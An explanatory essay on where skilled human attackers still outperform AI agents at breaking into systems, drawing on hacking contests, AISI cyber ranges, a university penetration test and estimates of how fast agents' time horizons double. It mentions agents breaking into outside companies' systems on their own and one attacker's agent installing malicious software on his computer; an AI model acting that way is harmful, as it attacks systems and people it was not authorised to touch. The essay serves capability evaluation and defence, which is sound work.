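# Where humans still outperform AI agents at circumventing restrictions

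## What is being compared, and how

Circumventing a restriction means getting past a barrier meant to keep people out of a computer system, a place or a procedure. Some people do this for a living, with permission (security testers) or without it (thieves and spies). Software built on large language models has recently begun to do it too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for this ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that models from two years earlier could barely finish beginner-level tasks. By December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models had taken over the research systems of a simulated company that AISI had secured with some care. It is hard to say in general which parts of the work skilled people still do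 better, because the answer depends on the test, what "better" means and which people are being compared.

### Restrictions, exploits and agents

An accountancy firm, for example, might keep its clients' payroll records on a server in a back office and protect them with staff passwords, a lock on the office, and a rule that a manager must approve any change to a client's bank details. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw in a system to do something its owner forbids. If the firm's appointment page has a flaw that exposes other people's messages, the exploit is a method that reliably reads those messages, not the flaw itself.

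An attacker can seldom reach the records with a single exploit. The appointment page might expose a receptionist's messages, one message might contain the password to a shared folder, and the folder might hold credentials for the payroll server. An exploit chain is a sequence like this, in which each step depends on the one before. Security testers have long worked this way. According to the *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, most tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would.

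A zero-day is a flaw that the system's maker doesn't know about when somebody finds or uses it. No repair exists, so a firm may have done everything right and still be open to attack. If the maker of the appointment software has issued a repair and the firm never installed it, the flaw is an ordinary one. The definition in NIST's *zero day attack* covers hardware as well as software, so the electronic lock on the back office could have a zero-day too.

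An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next action towards a goal. For example, an agent given the task of reaching payroll records would run a command, read the result and choose the next command. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools, saves notes when the model's working memory fills up, and may start sub-agents to work on parts of the task. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how long it can work.

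An agent's result depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so it shouldn't be credited to the model alone. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds on a university network. It finished ahead of half the human professionals in one scaffold and behind all of them in another.

### Four settings

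In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), entrants break into prepared targets to recover hidden strings. A CTF version of the accountancy firm would be just the appointment page on its own server, with a hidden string in place of the messages. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's tests, Ghanem (2025) said CTFs are appealing because a computer can grade an attempt by comparing two strings, and because public contests come with a record of how human players did. He also listed many shortcomings. The targets are mostly Linux servers, every machine can reach every other, and false trails and monitoring are rare. Contests also leave out much of the reconnaissance in a real attack because it would bore players, though Ghanem thought this work was probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring when comparing people with models. Solutions to public challenges also end up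 online, so models may have been trained on them. Some contests pit attackers against live defenders, but according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) their networks remain simple.

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Here it would copy all of the firm's systems, from the appointment page to the payroll server, with barriers between them. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes some ranges that mix real equipment with virtual machines and add simulated internet traffic. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps fall into nine milestones, so that an attempt that stops halfway still earns a score.

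Such a range mostly omits the two ends of an attack. AISI's attack chains start after the intruder has gained access to the network, and when a listener asked Ghanem about tricking users into giving up their credentials, he said the ranges did not test it. At the other end, as of mid-2026, no defender responded and an agent lost nothing by setting off alarms. In the copy of the accountancy firm, the intruder would already be at a desk inside, the building would be empty, and the builder would usually have made sure that there was some way to reach the records. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes a similar criticism of cyber tests in general, which it says seldom require an agent to get from a public website into the internal network or to keep making progress while defenders push back.

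A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems and report the flaws. The systems are in real use, and nobody has planted a vulnerability for the testers to find, but the testers must follow rules. Lin and colleagues gave ten professionals and several agents access to a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, and the rules forbade destructive or seriously disruptive actions. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and compared them with the first ten hours of runs by the researchers' own agent. While the agents worked, one researcher watched and could stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Unlike real intruders, the participants were expected by the university and gained nothing by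 avoiding detection.

Real intrusions offer what the other settings lack, but they don't allow a fair comparison between humans and agents. Nobody sends a person and an agent against the same firm on equal terms, and the public record includes only intrusions that someone noticed and disclosed. The record is also less informative about hard targets than its size suggests. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, but it attributes the main risk to companies to missing updates and missing basic security measures. The record now includes AI agents too. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into outside companies' systems on their own.

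### What "outperform" can mean

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. It is harder to measure for people than for agents, because a person remembers earlier attempts while an agent can start afresh each time. An agent's success rate also depends on its token budget. For the time comparisons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable over the years, and acknowledged that this cap understates what the models can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

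The hardest target an attacker has reached differs from reliability, which is what the attacker can do nearly every time. One success in ten attempts is enough to count a target as reached, so the gap between the two measures can be wide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, measured models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. The hardest target matters to a thief who needs to get into any one accountancy firm in the country, while a thief with a single chance at one particular firm needs reliability.

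Speed and cost can favour a contestant who is otherwise weaker. Lin and colleagues put one version of their agent at 18 dollars an hour, against 60 for a professional tester. But an hourly rate excludes the cost of checking false alarms, and their agent raised more of those than the professionals did. Cost per success is more informative where testers report it. In December, AISI reported a median of 168 dollars for the newer of its two successful models.

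Another skill is avoiding detection, which most tests give no weight. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* treats evasion as separate from finding flaws and attacking networks. This seems right, because an intruder can get past every barrier and still fail if the first one triggers an alarm.

Some studies combine several measures into one score, so the ranking depends on the formula. Lin and colleagues gave each valid finding a score for technical complexity and a weight for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and added these up across all findings. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received a slightly lower complexity score. The person with the highest severity score came fourth overall because others had found more complex flaws. A client concerned only with the most severe flaws would have ranked the participants differently.

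The choice of human opponent can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. Lin and colleagues' agent placed second in a field with ten professionals, beating the median professional but losing to the best. A team would have been much harder to beat, because the professionals reported between 3 and 13 valid flaws each, with so little overlap that together they had 49 different ones. The agent was hardly a single contestant either, since it ran up to eight sub-agents at once. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires evaluators to state how many people took part and what qualified them, because outsiders can learn little from a comparison with unspecified "experts". The same reasoning applies to security tests.

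An agent can also be compared with a person who uses AI, perhaps its most realistic rival. AISI staff spent two weeks searching a test copy of their own platform with the help of several frontier models. Among other things, they found a misconfiguration that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. If the strongest attacker is a person working with AI, people could still add something even where an agent alone beats a person working without AI. AISI's December test doesn't address this because, as Help Net Security pointed out, the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

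### Hardened and actively defended targets

A hardened target is one whose owner has configured and patched it to be difficult to break into. An actively defended target is one where people or software watch for intruders and respond during the attack. If the accountancy firm installed every update and configured its systems securely, but left them unmonitored over the weekend, they would be hardened but not actively defended. Another firm might run old software but employ someone who disconnects a suspicious machine within minutes, which would make it actively defended without being hardened.

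AISI's Zero Energy, the range that the two OpenAI models solved in December, is hardened. It had three separate internal domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Its machines also ran automatic protection software, so the range was not entirely passive, but no security team watched it and no person or AI system handled the incident as it unfolded. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace whoever is watching.

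A mistake is more serious against an active defence, because the intruder may lose any access already gained. Against a hardened target with no defenders, a failed attempt only uses up time and tokens, and the intruder can try again.

### Why length matters

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and an attacker who succeeds at each step with the same probability, independently of the others. The attack works only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply:

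| Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An attacker whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% would look barely better in a test of single steps but would succeed nearly four times as often over the whole chain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model, with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, fitted METR's early results well. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He took the fit as a hint that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

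The multiplication holds only if the first failure ends the attempt. Suppose an attacker with a 95% chance at each step notices each failure and retries once by a different method that is just as likely to work. The chance per step rises to 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. If the second method fails for the same reason as the first, the retry gains nothing. If defenders have an even chance of throwing the intruder out after each failed try, the 92% drops to about 43%. In practice the steps are also not independent, since an attacker who can handle one of the firm's servers can probably handle a similar one, and this pushes the true figure above the simple product.

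Ord later dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as a task proceeds, and falls more steeply for people than for agents. If this analysis is right, a person would be more likely than an agent with the same 50% horizon to succeed at very long tasks.

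But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and half carry 10%. The average risk in the first hour is 30%. Most of the attempts that survive that hour are on easy tasks, so the average risk in the second hour is about 24%, although no single task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can help by showing whether failures cluster on particular tasks. Zhao's method, which relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in one release of METR's data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. Observing agents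 as they work would be a better way to find out whether they recover from mistakes.

### The claimed human advantages

The case that humans still outperform AI agents rests on four claims. The first is that skilled attackers can complete a long attack even when nobody knows a route to the goal. The second is that they recover better from repeated failure because they recognise dead ends and change their approach. The third is that experienced attackers have tacit knowledge, learned on the job and seldom written down, of how to stay unnoticed and how a live target is likely to react. The fourth is that people can get in through social engineering (deceiving or persuading someone to let them past) or by walking up to the back office in person.

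## The view that the best humans remain ahead

The four claimed advantages belong to skilled people rather than average ones. Those who think people remain ahead argue that agents should be compared with the best people, who they say still win on the hardest targets. A bank with well-protected systems needs to know whether the strongest attacker would succeed, since an average one would fail. The average for everyone who enters a hacking contest includes hundreds of beginners, so agents can beat it comfortably without reaching any target that the best people couldn't already reach.

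Running more agents may not close such a gap, because many agents use the same few models and tend to fail on the same problems. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports an experiment in which several agent designs attempted 30 new web challenges. The strongest designs each solved 19 and failed on many of the same types of flaw. People seem to vary more. In Lin and colleagues' university test, the professionals mostly found different flaws from one another.

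### NeuroGrid

The main evidence for this view comes from NeuroGrid, a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025. Hack The Box runs such contests and sells security training. Entrants had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges in nine fields, including cryptography, web security and forensics. Human-only teams and AI-agent teams worked on the same challenges in separate competitions. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge.

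For each challenge, the company divided the solve rate of the AI teams by that of the human teams, and then averaged these ratios. The AI teams' advantage shrank as the company narrowed the comparison to higher-ranked teams:

| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human solve rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

At the very top, the order reversed. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

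However, the AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about four times as fast as the human teams in that tier, by median time. The top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams, so a few different entrants could have changed that figure considerably. The difference across the whole field is less clear, because Hack The Box puts the AI teams 43% ahead while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

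The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by an entrant whose agent came fifth among the AI teams, lists one medium challenge and two hard ones, and reports that the top human team solved all three. If the 120 AI teams had pooled their answers, they would have solved 33 challenges, three fewer than the top human team. The pooled total supports the view better than the score of 36 to 32, because a single AI team might have lost through bad luck or a poor scaffold.

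### How agents can win on average and lose at the top

The best human team can beat every agent team even when agents do better on average. Suppose ten human teams and ten agent teams attempt 36 challenges. Six human teams solve none, three solve ten each and one solves all 36, for an average of 6.6. Two agent teams solve none, seven solve 16 each and one solves 32, for an average of 14.4. The agent average is more than twice the human average, but the best human team solves four more challenges than the best agent team.

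NeuroGrid's results roughly fit this pattern. Of the 958 human teams, 517 solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams had a solve rate of 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7.

The rest of the gap to 3.2 probably comes from averaging the ratios of individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve another. The two ratios are 2 and 8, and their average is 5, although the AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges per team.

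Comparing the best human team with the best AI team has the opposite problem, because it favours the larger group. There were eight times as many human teams, so if the two groups had been equally good, the best of the 1,078 teams would still have been human about 89% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether agents are better than people, team for team, should correct for this, but a bank that wants to know whether anybody could break in should not, because the large number of people who practise hacking is one reason the best are so good.

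### Flags and challenges

The winning AI team came from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells a security agent. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that their agent captured 41 of 45 flags, which looks better than 32 of 36 challenges. A challenge can contain more than one flag, or hidden string, and 0ca mentions a forensics challenge with five. The two scores agree if the agent missed one flag in each of four challenges.

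The company's figure for the speed of human teams does need correcting. In their discussion section, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach a score that their agent reached in 64 minutes. But in their results, the slower time belongs to 0ca, who had entered an agent.

### Doubts about the comparison

Hack The Box describes the AI teams at NeuroGrid as having humans in the loop, and 0ca's account gives an idea of what that could involve. 0ca describes the role as purely supervisory, but it included launching the agents, noticing when they stopped, and encouraging them to try something else when they gave up. 0ca also switched models and scaffolds during the contest and used a more interactive method for five of the challenges.

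This makes the result harder to interpret, because the operators could have raised or lowered the agents' score. If they helped, agents alone would have solved fewer than 32 challenges, and the best human team's lead over them would have been larger. But the operators may have been worse hackers than the winners of the human contest, or may have had too little money to use their agents properly. 0ca kept costs down at first and tried one of the most successful combinations only on the last day, when it solved two hard challenges and two medium ones.

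The human-only teams may have had help too. The LakeCTF contest bans language models, but its organisers concede in *The no-LLM policy* that they cannot fully enforce the ban while players use their own computers. This is no reason to think that NeuroGrid's winners cheated, but "human-only" describes the rules they entered under more reliably than how they worked.

The models are also a year old. 0ca used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex, among others. Newer OpenAI models have taken over AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy. The three challenges that no AI team solved are therefore good evidence of a gap in November 2025, but weak evidence of one in December 2026 unless current models still fail on them.

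Finally, Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the result. It advises companies to keep their best people and train the others, and it sells that training. I would trust its scores more than its interpretation, which the scores don't always support. For example, it describes coding and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) as close to parity among elite teams, but its ratios for those fields are 2.09 and 2.17 in favour of AI.

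 Alias Robotics has the opposite interest, since it sells an agent, and its count matches the organiser's.

### Contests since NeuroGrid

Easier contests no longer separate the best people from agents. At the BSidesSF contest in San Francisco in 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 challenges. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an entrant's account, reports that the top ten teams had automated the whole process and that most challenges were solved within minutes of release. A year earlier, only the winning team came close to solving everything. The entrant, who finished fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

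Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI could not solve most of the challenges at harder contests, such as DEF CON's, on its own. Many contests reduce the value of a challenge as more teams solve it, so a challenge that every agent can solve becomes worth very little, and the few that agents can't solve decide who wins.

But organisers increasingly choose challenges that are hard for language models. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), another entrant's account, describes organisers who worked hard to make their five challenges difficult for language models, particularly Claude Opus and Mythos. Real systems are seldom designed to confuse a language model. If organisers discard the puzzles that agents find easy, people will look better in the final than they would on a random selection of hard targets.

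Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, allowed an AI entrant into its final for the first time in July 2026. The agent, which The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) attributes to the Korean university KAIST and the contest's organisers, competed against people in real time. It came 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). This is more recent evidence that strong teams can beat an agent, but the same article credits the winning strategy to a combination of several AI models, so the agent may have lost to people with better agents.

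### The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

The same difficulty affects the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for corporate security teams that Hack The Box held from 15 to 20 May. It consisted mainly of separate puzzles, and teams could have up to 30 members. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 designated agent accounts across 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25. In Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the company's chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, takes this as a sign that AI works alongside the strongest practitioners rather than replacing them. However, the result in the article's headline comes from NeuroGrid, not the 2026 contest.

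The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but the agents' true contribution could be well above or below that, because each flag is credited to the account that submitted it. If an agent solved a challenge and a person submitted the flag, the flag would count as human. An agent's account could also submit an answer that a person had worked out.

The rankings also don't show that agents helped. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, and Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't prove a cause. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from three in 2025, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest instead of 16.3, but the challenges, the entrants and their other tools had also changed. To measure what agents contributed, the organiser would have had to compare similar teams with and without agents on the same challenges.

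### Contests against live opponents

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that agents have nearly mastered prepared puzzles and argue that contests should move to a format called attack-and-defence. A prepared puzzle doesn't change and has a fixed answer, so an agent can try many approaches at once and keep going without resting. In attack-and-defence, each team runs its own systems and tries to break into its rivals' systems. A rival may repair a flaw before an attacker can use it again, and a team that repairs its own flaws carelessly may stop its systems from working. The researchers believe this format tests adaptive reasoning and resilience, which they describe as "uniquely human, for now".

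Their evidence for the first half of this argument comes from five puzzle contests in 2025. One of them, run by the industrial security company Dragos, also shows the limits of that mastery. The AI agent was the first entrant to reach 10,000 points and briefly led more than 1,200 teams. It scored its last points after about 20 hours, its operators stopped it at 24, and it finished sixth when the contest ended at 48. The top three teams finished 1,000 points ahead of it, the value of one challenge it had failed to solve. The early stop explains some of its drop in rank, but the agent had already gone more than three hours without scoring.

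The paper calls this the "last 5% problem". The challenges that resisted its agent typically required cultural knowledge, contained deliberate obfuscation, or had several stages with hidden dependencies. This fits the view that people keep an advantage on the hardest targets. The second half of the argument is less well supported, because none of the five contests was attack-and-defence and the paper relies on other work for that claim. Machines have also competed in this format. Shapira recounts how seven automated systems attacked one another and repaired their own software in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The systems ran on a purpose-built operating system much simpler than an ordinary one, and they faced no human opponents.

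A closer test of agents against people took place in April 2026, at an American contest in which student teams defend a network against professional attackers. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents, which worked with little human help against ten student teams of eight. The agents came seventh of the 11 teams. This supports the claim that people cope better with a live opponent, but the agents were defending, so the result doesn't measure their ability to break in. Two of the attackers also concentrated on the agents' network while their colleagues attacked the students, so the teams did not face identical opposition.

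The attackers used agents for much of their work. One praised the speed this gave him, but one of his agents began installing malicious software on his own computer. The two who attacked Anthropic's team gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, although they sometimes left the agents running while they went out for lunch. People still chose the strategy, while agents carried out a growing share of it.

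The DEF CON final in Las Vegas in August 2026 was a harder attack-and-defence contest. Twelve of 686 teams qualified. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers penalised teams that relied on AI alone in the qualifying round but allowed unrestricted use of AI in the final. The winner, Blue Water, scored 578,103 points, about 27% more than the runner-up. Georgia Tech, which had nine participants on the team, describes unusual challenges, including a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emoji. Teams could also win back some of the points for a stolen flag if they found it in recordings of network traffic.

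Blue Water's victory doesn't show that people won without agents. Georgia Tech reports that a member of the team had brought an AI tool to the previous year's final, where the tool solved a challenge in record time. The company AUTOCRYPT won another contest at DEF CON in 2026, on hacking cars, finishing all the challenges in 25 of the 50 hours allowed, ahead of 82 other teams. AUTOCRYPT (2026) says that its researchers ran several agents at once, reviewed their findings and decided what to do next.

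서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026) describes a separate DEF CON contest in which about 200 teams built agents from a supplied AI model and the agents chose their own attacks, with no people involved in the solving. The agents competed only with each other, so the ranking doesn't show whether a skilled person would have beaten the best one. An attack-and-defence final between unaided people, unaided agents and mixed teams would show which is strongest. The DEF CON final, which allowed everyone to use AI, supports the narrower view that the best attackers are still teams of people, but may no longer be people working without AI.

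## The view that agents are closing the gap within months

Those who think agents are closing the gap argue that each human advantage was measured against the models of the time, and that newer models soon removed it. In April 2025, Hack The Box held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams matched the people on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but people far outperformed them on the final, multi-step challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of 32 steps.

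No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, the hardened range that two models had solved by December. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it will slow down.

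The speed of agents' improvement matters more than who won the last contest when a bank is buying defences meant to last three years. If agents' abilities double every few months, a human lead measured in November may be gone before the bank has installed them.

But the fact that models keep passing new tests is weaker evidence of a closing gap than it seems. Evaluators learn little from a test that every model passes, or from one that no model will pass for a decade, so they tend to build tests slightly too hard for current models. The next few models are likely to pass those tests. Evaluators also seldom test human advantages that a computer can't easily grade, such as talking one's way past a receptionist. Measuring how quickly successive models improve on one fixed set of tasks gives stronger evidence.

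### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI does this with its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in fields such as reverse engineering and web security. Each task has a human time, which is how long a cyber expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task has a human time of 12 hours.

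Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. AISI then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes it as a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its simplest form, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

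where t is the human time, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the success rate is 80%. For example, if h is 80 minutes and b is 0.86, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The same model would still solve about 18% of eight-hour tasks, so a short horizon doesn't mean that long tasks are out of reach.

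AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is also sixteen minutes. AISI limits this estimate to cases where the model uses at most 2.5 million tokens and the tasks resemble those in the suite. Without the token limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can no longer tell from the suite where their success rate drops below 80%.

### The doubling times

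AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure first published the next month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). At the revised rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

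Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other researchers have found similar rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a doubling time of about five months, based on five sets of cyber tasks. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

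The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. Peters estimated a 50% success horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, while Lyptus estimated about three hours for two models from February 2026. Together, these figures imply nearly five doublings in eight months, far faster than either study found on its own tasks. The length of a horizon evidently depends a great deal on the tasks and people a researcher uses. The growth rate is more robust, although these studies use similar methods and may share the same errors. The starting date also matters, since Lyptus's doubling time is 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019.

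The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*, from an industry body that represents AI developers, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends rather than a jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved largely right. But that test measures programming, and the models AISI tested beat the trend on cyber tasks. Even without a jump, a steady doubling every five months would be fast enough to support the view that agents are catching up.

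### From 16 minutes to eight hours

If these rates held from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, a model would reach a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, between August 2027 and around the start of 2029. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 23 months at 4.7 months each and 39 months at eight months each.

In mid-May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks in the suite that take humans eight hours or more. It solved them on every attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the limit.

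The comparison exaggerates how badly the forecast failed, because solving the six longest tasks is not the same as having an eight-hour horizon. AISI fits its curve to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks pull the horizon down. In *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July, AISI put the frontier at only about two hours with 2.5 million tokens (and about 14 hours with 50 million). The forecast for two hours was wrong by much less:

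| Target | Doublings from 16 minutes | At 8 months each | At 4.7 months each | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months | A model solved all six longest tasks within 8 months |
| Two hours | 2.9 | 23 months | 14 months | The frontier reached it within about 9 months |

Sonnet 4.5 is also a poor starting point. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places it below the cyber frontier, so part of the apparent progress is the gap between it and better models of the same period. If one of those models already had a horizon of 32 minutes, reaching two hours nine months later would match the 4.7-month trend almost exactly. AISI's fit avoids this problem by using only the best models at each date, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still well above the trend. The forecast was therefore too slow, but probably by months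 rather than a year or more.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model could do well on separate tasks and still fail to combine them into an attack. AISI's cyber ranges test this, although AISI doesn't use them to estimate time horizons because it had only two when it made its estimates. The larger one, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and AISI's post of April 2026 adds Mythos Preview:

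| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The average rose almost sixfold in 18 months at equal budgets. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts in its first test, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's May results. By July, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range on average.

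Counting steps understates how much work remained. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimated a human expert would need. The last ten steps would have taken the expert the other eight hours, about three times as long per step. Measured in human time, going from 22 steps to 32 was therefore a larger advance than going from zero to 22.

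Completion rates magnify small improvements at each step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would succeed about 98.4% of the time. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish the two versions of Mythos Preview with confidence. A model with a true completion rate of 45% would have a 27% chance of finishing three or fewer runs out of ten, and a 26% chance of finishing six or more.

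Cooling Tower gives clearer evidence of a change between the two versions. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. The most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete the attack either. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

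The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned in April against reading its failure as a human advantage in attacking industrial equipment. A failed test shows that a model couldn't get past some obstacle, but people have to examine the run to find out which ability was missing.

### How soon others get the same abilities

Most of these results come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. Human attackers may therefore keep their advantage somewhat longer over the agents that criminals can freely use than over the best agents.

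AISI estimated in July 2026 that this adds four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On the narrow tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the longer lag less weight because it had only a few ranges. It also doesn't know whether open models stall on them because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

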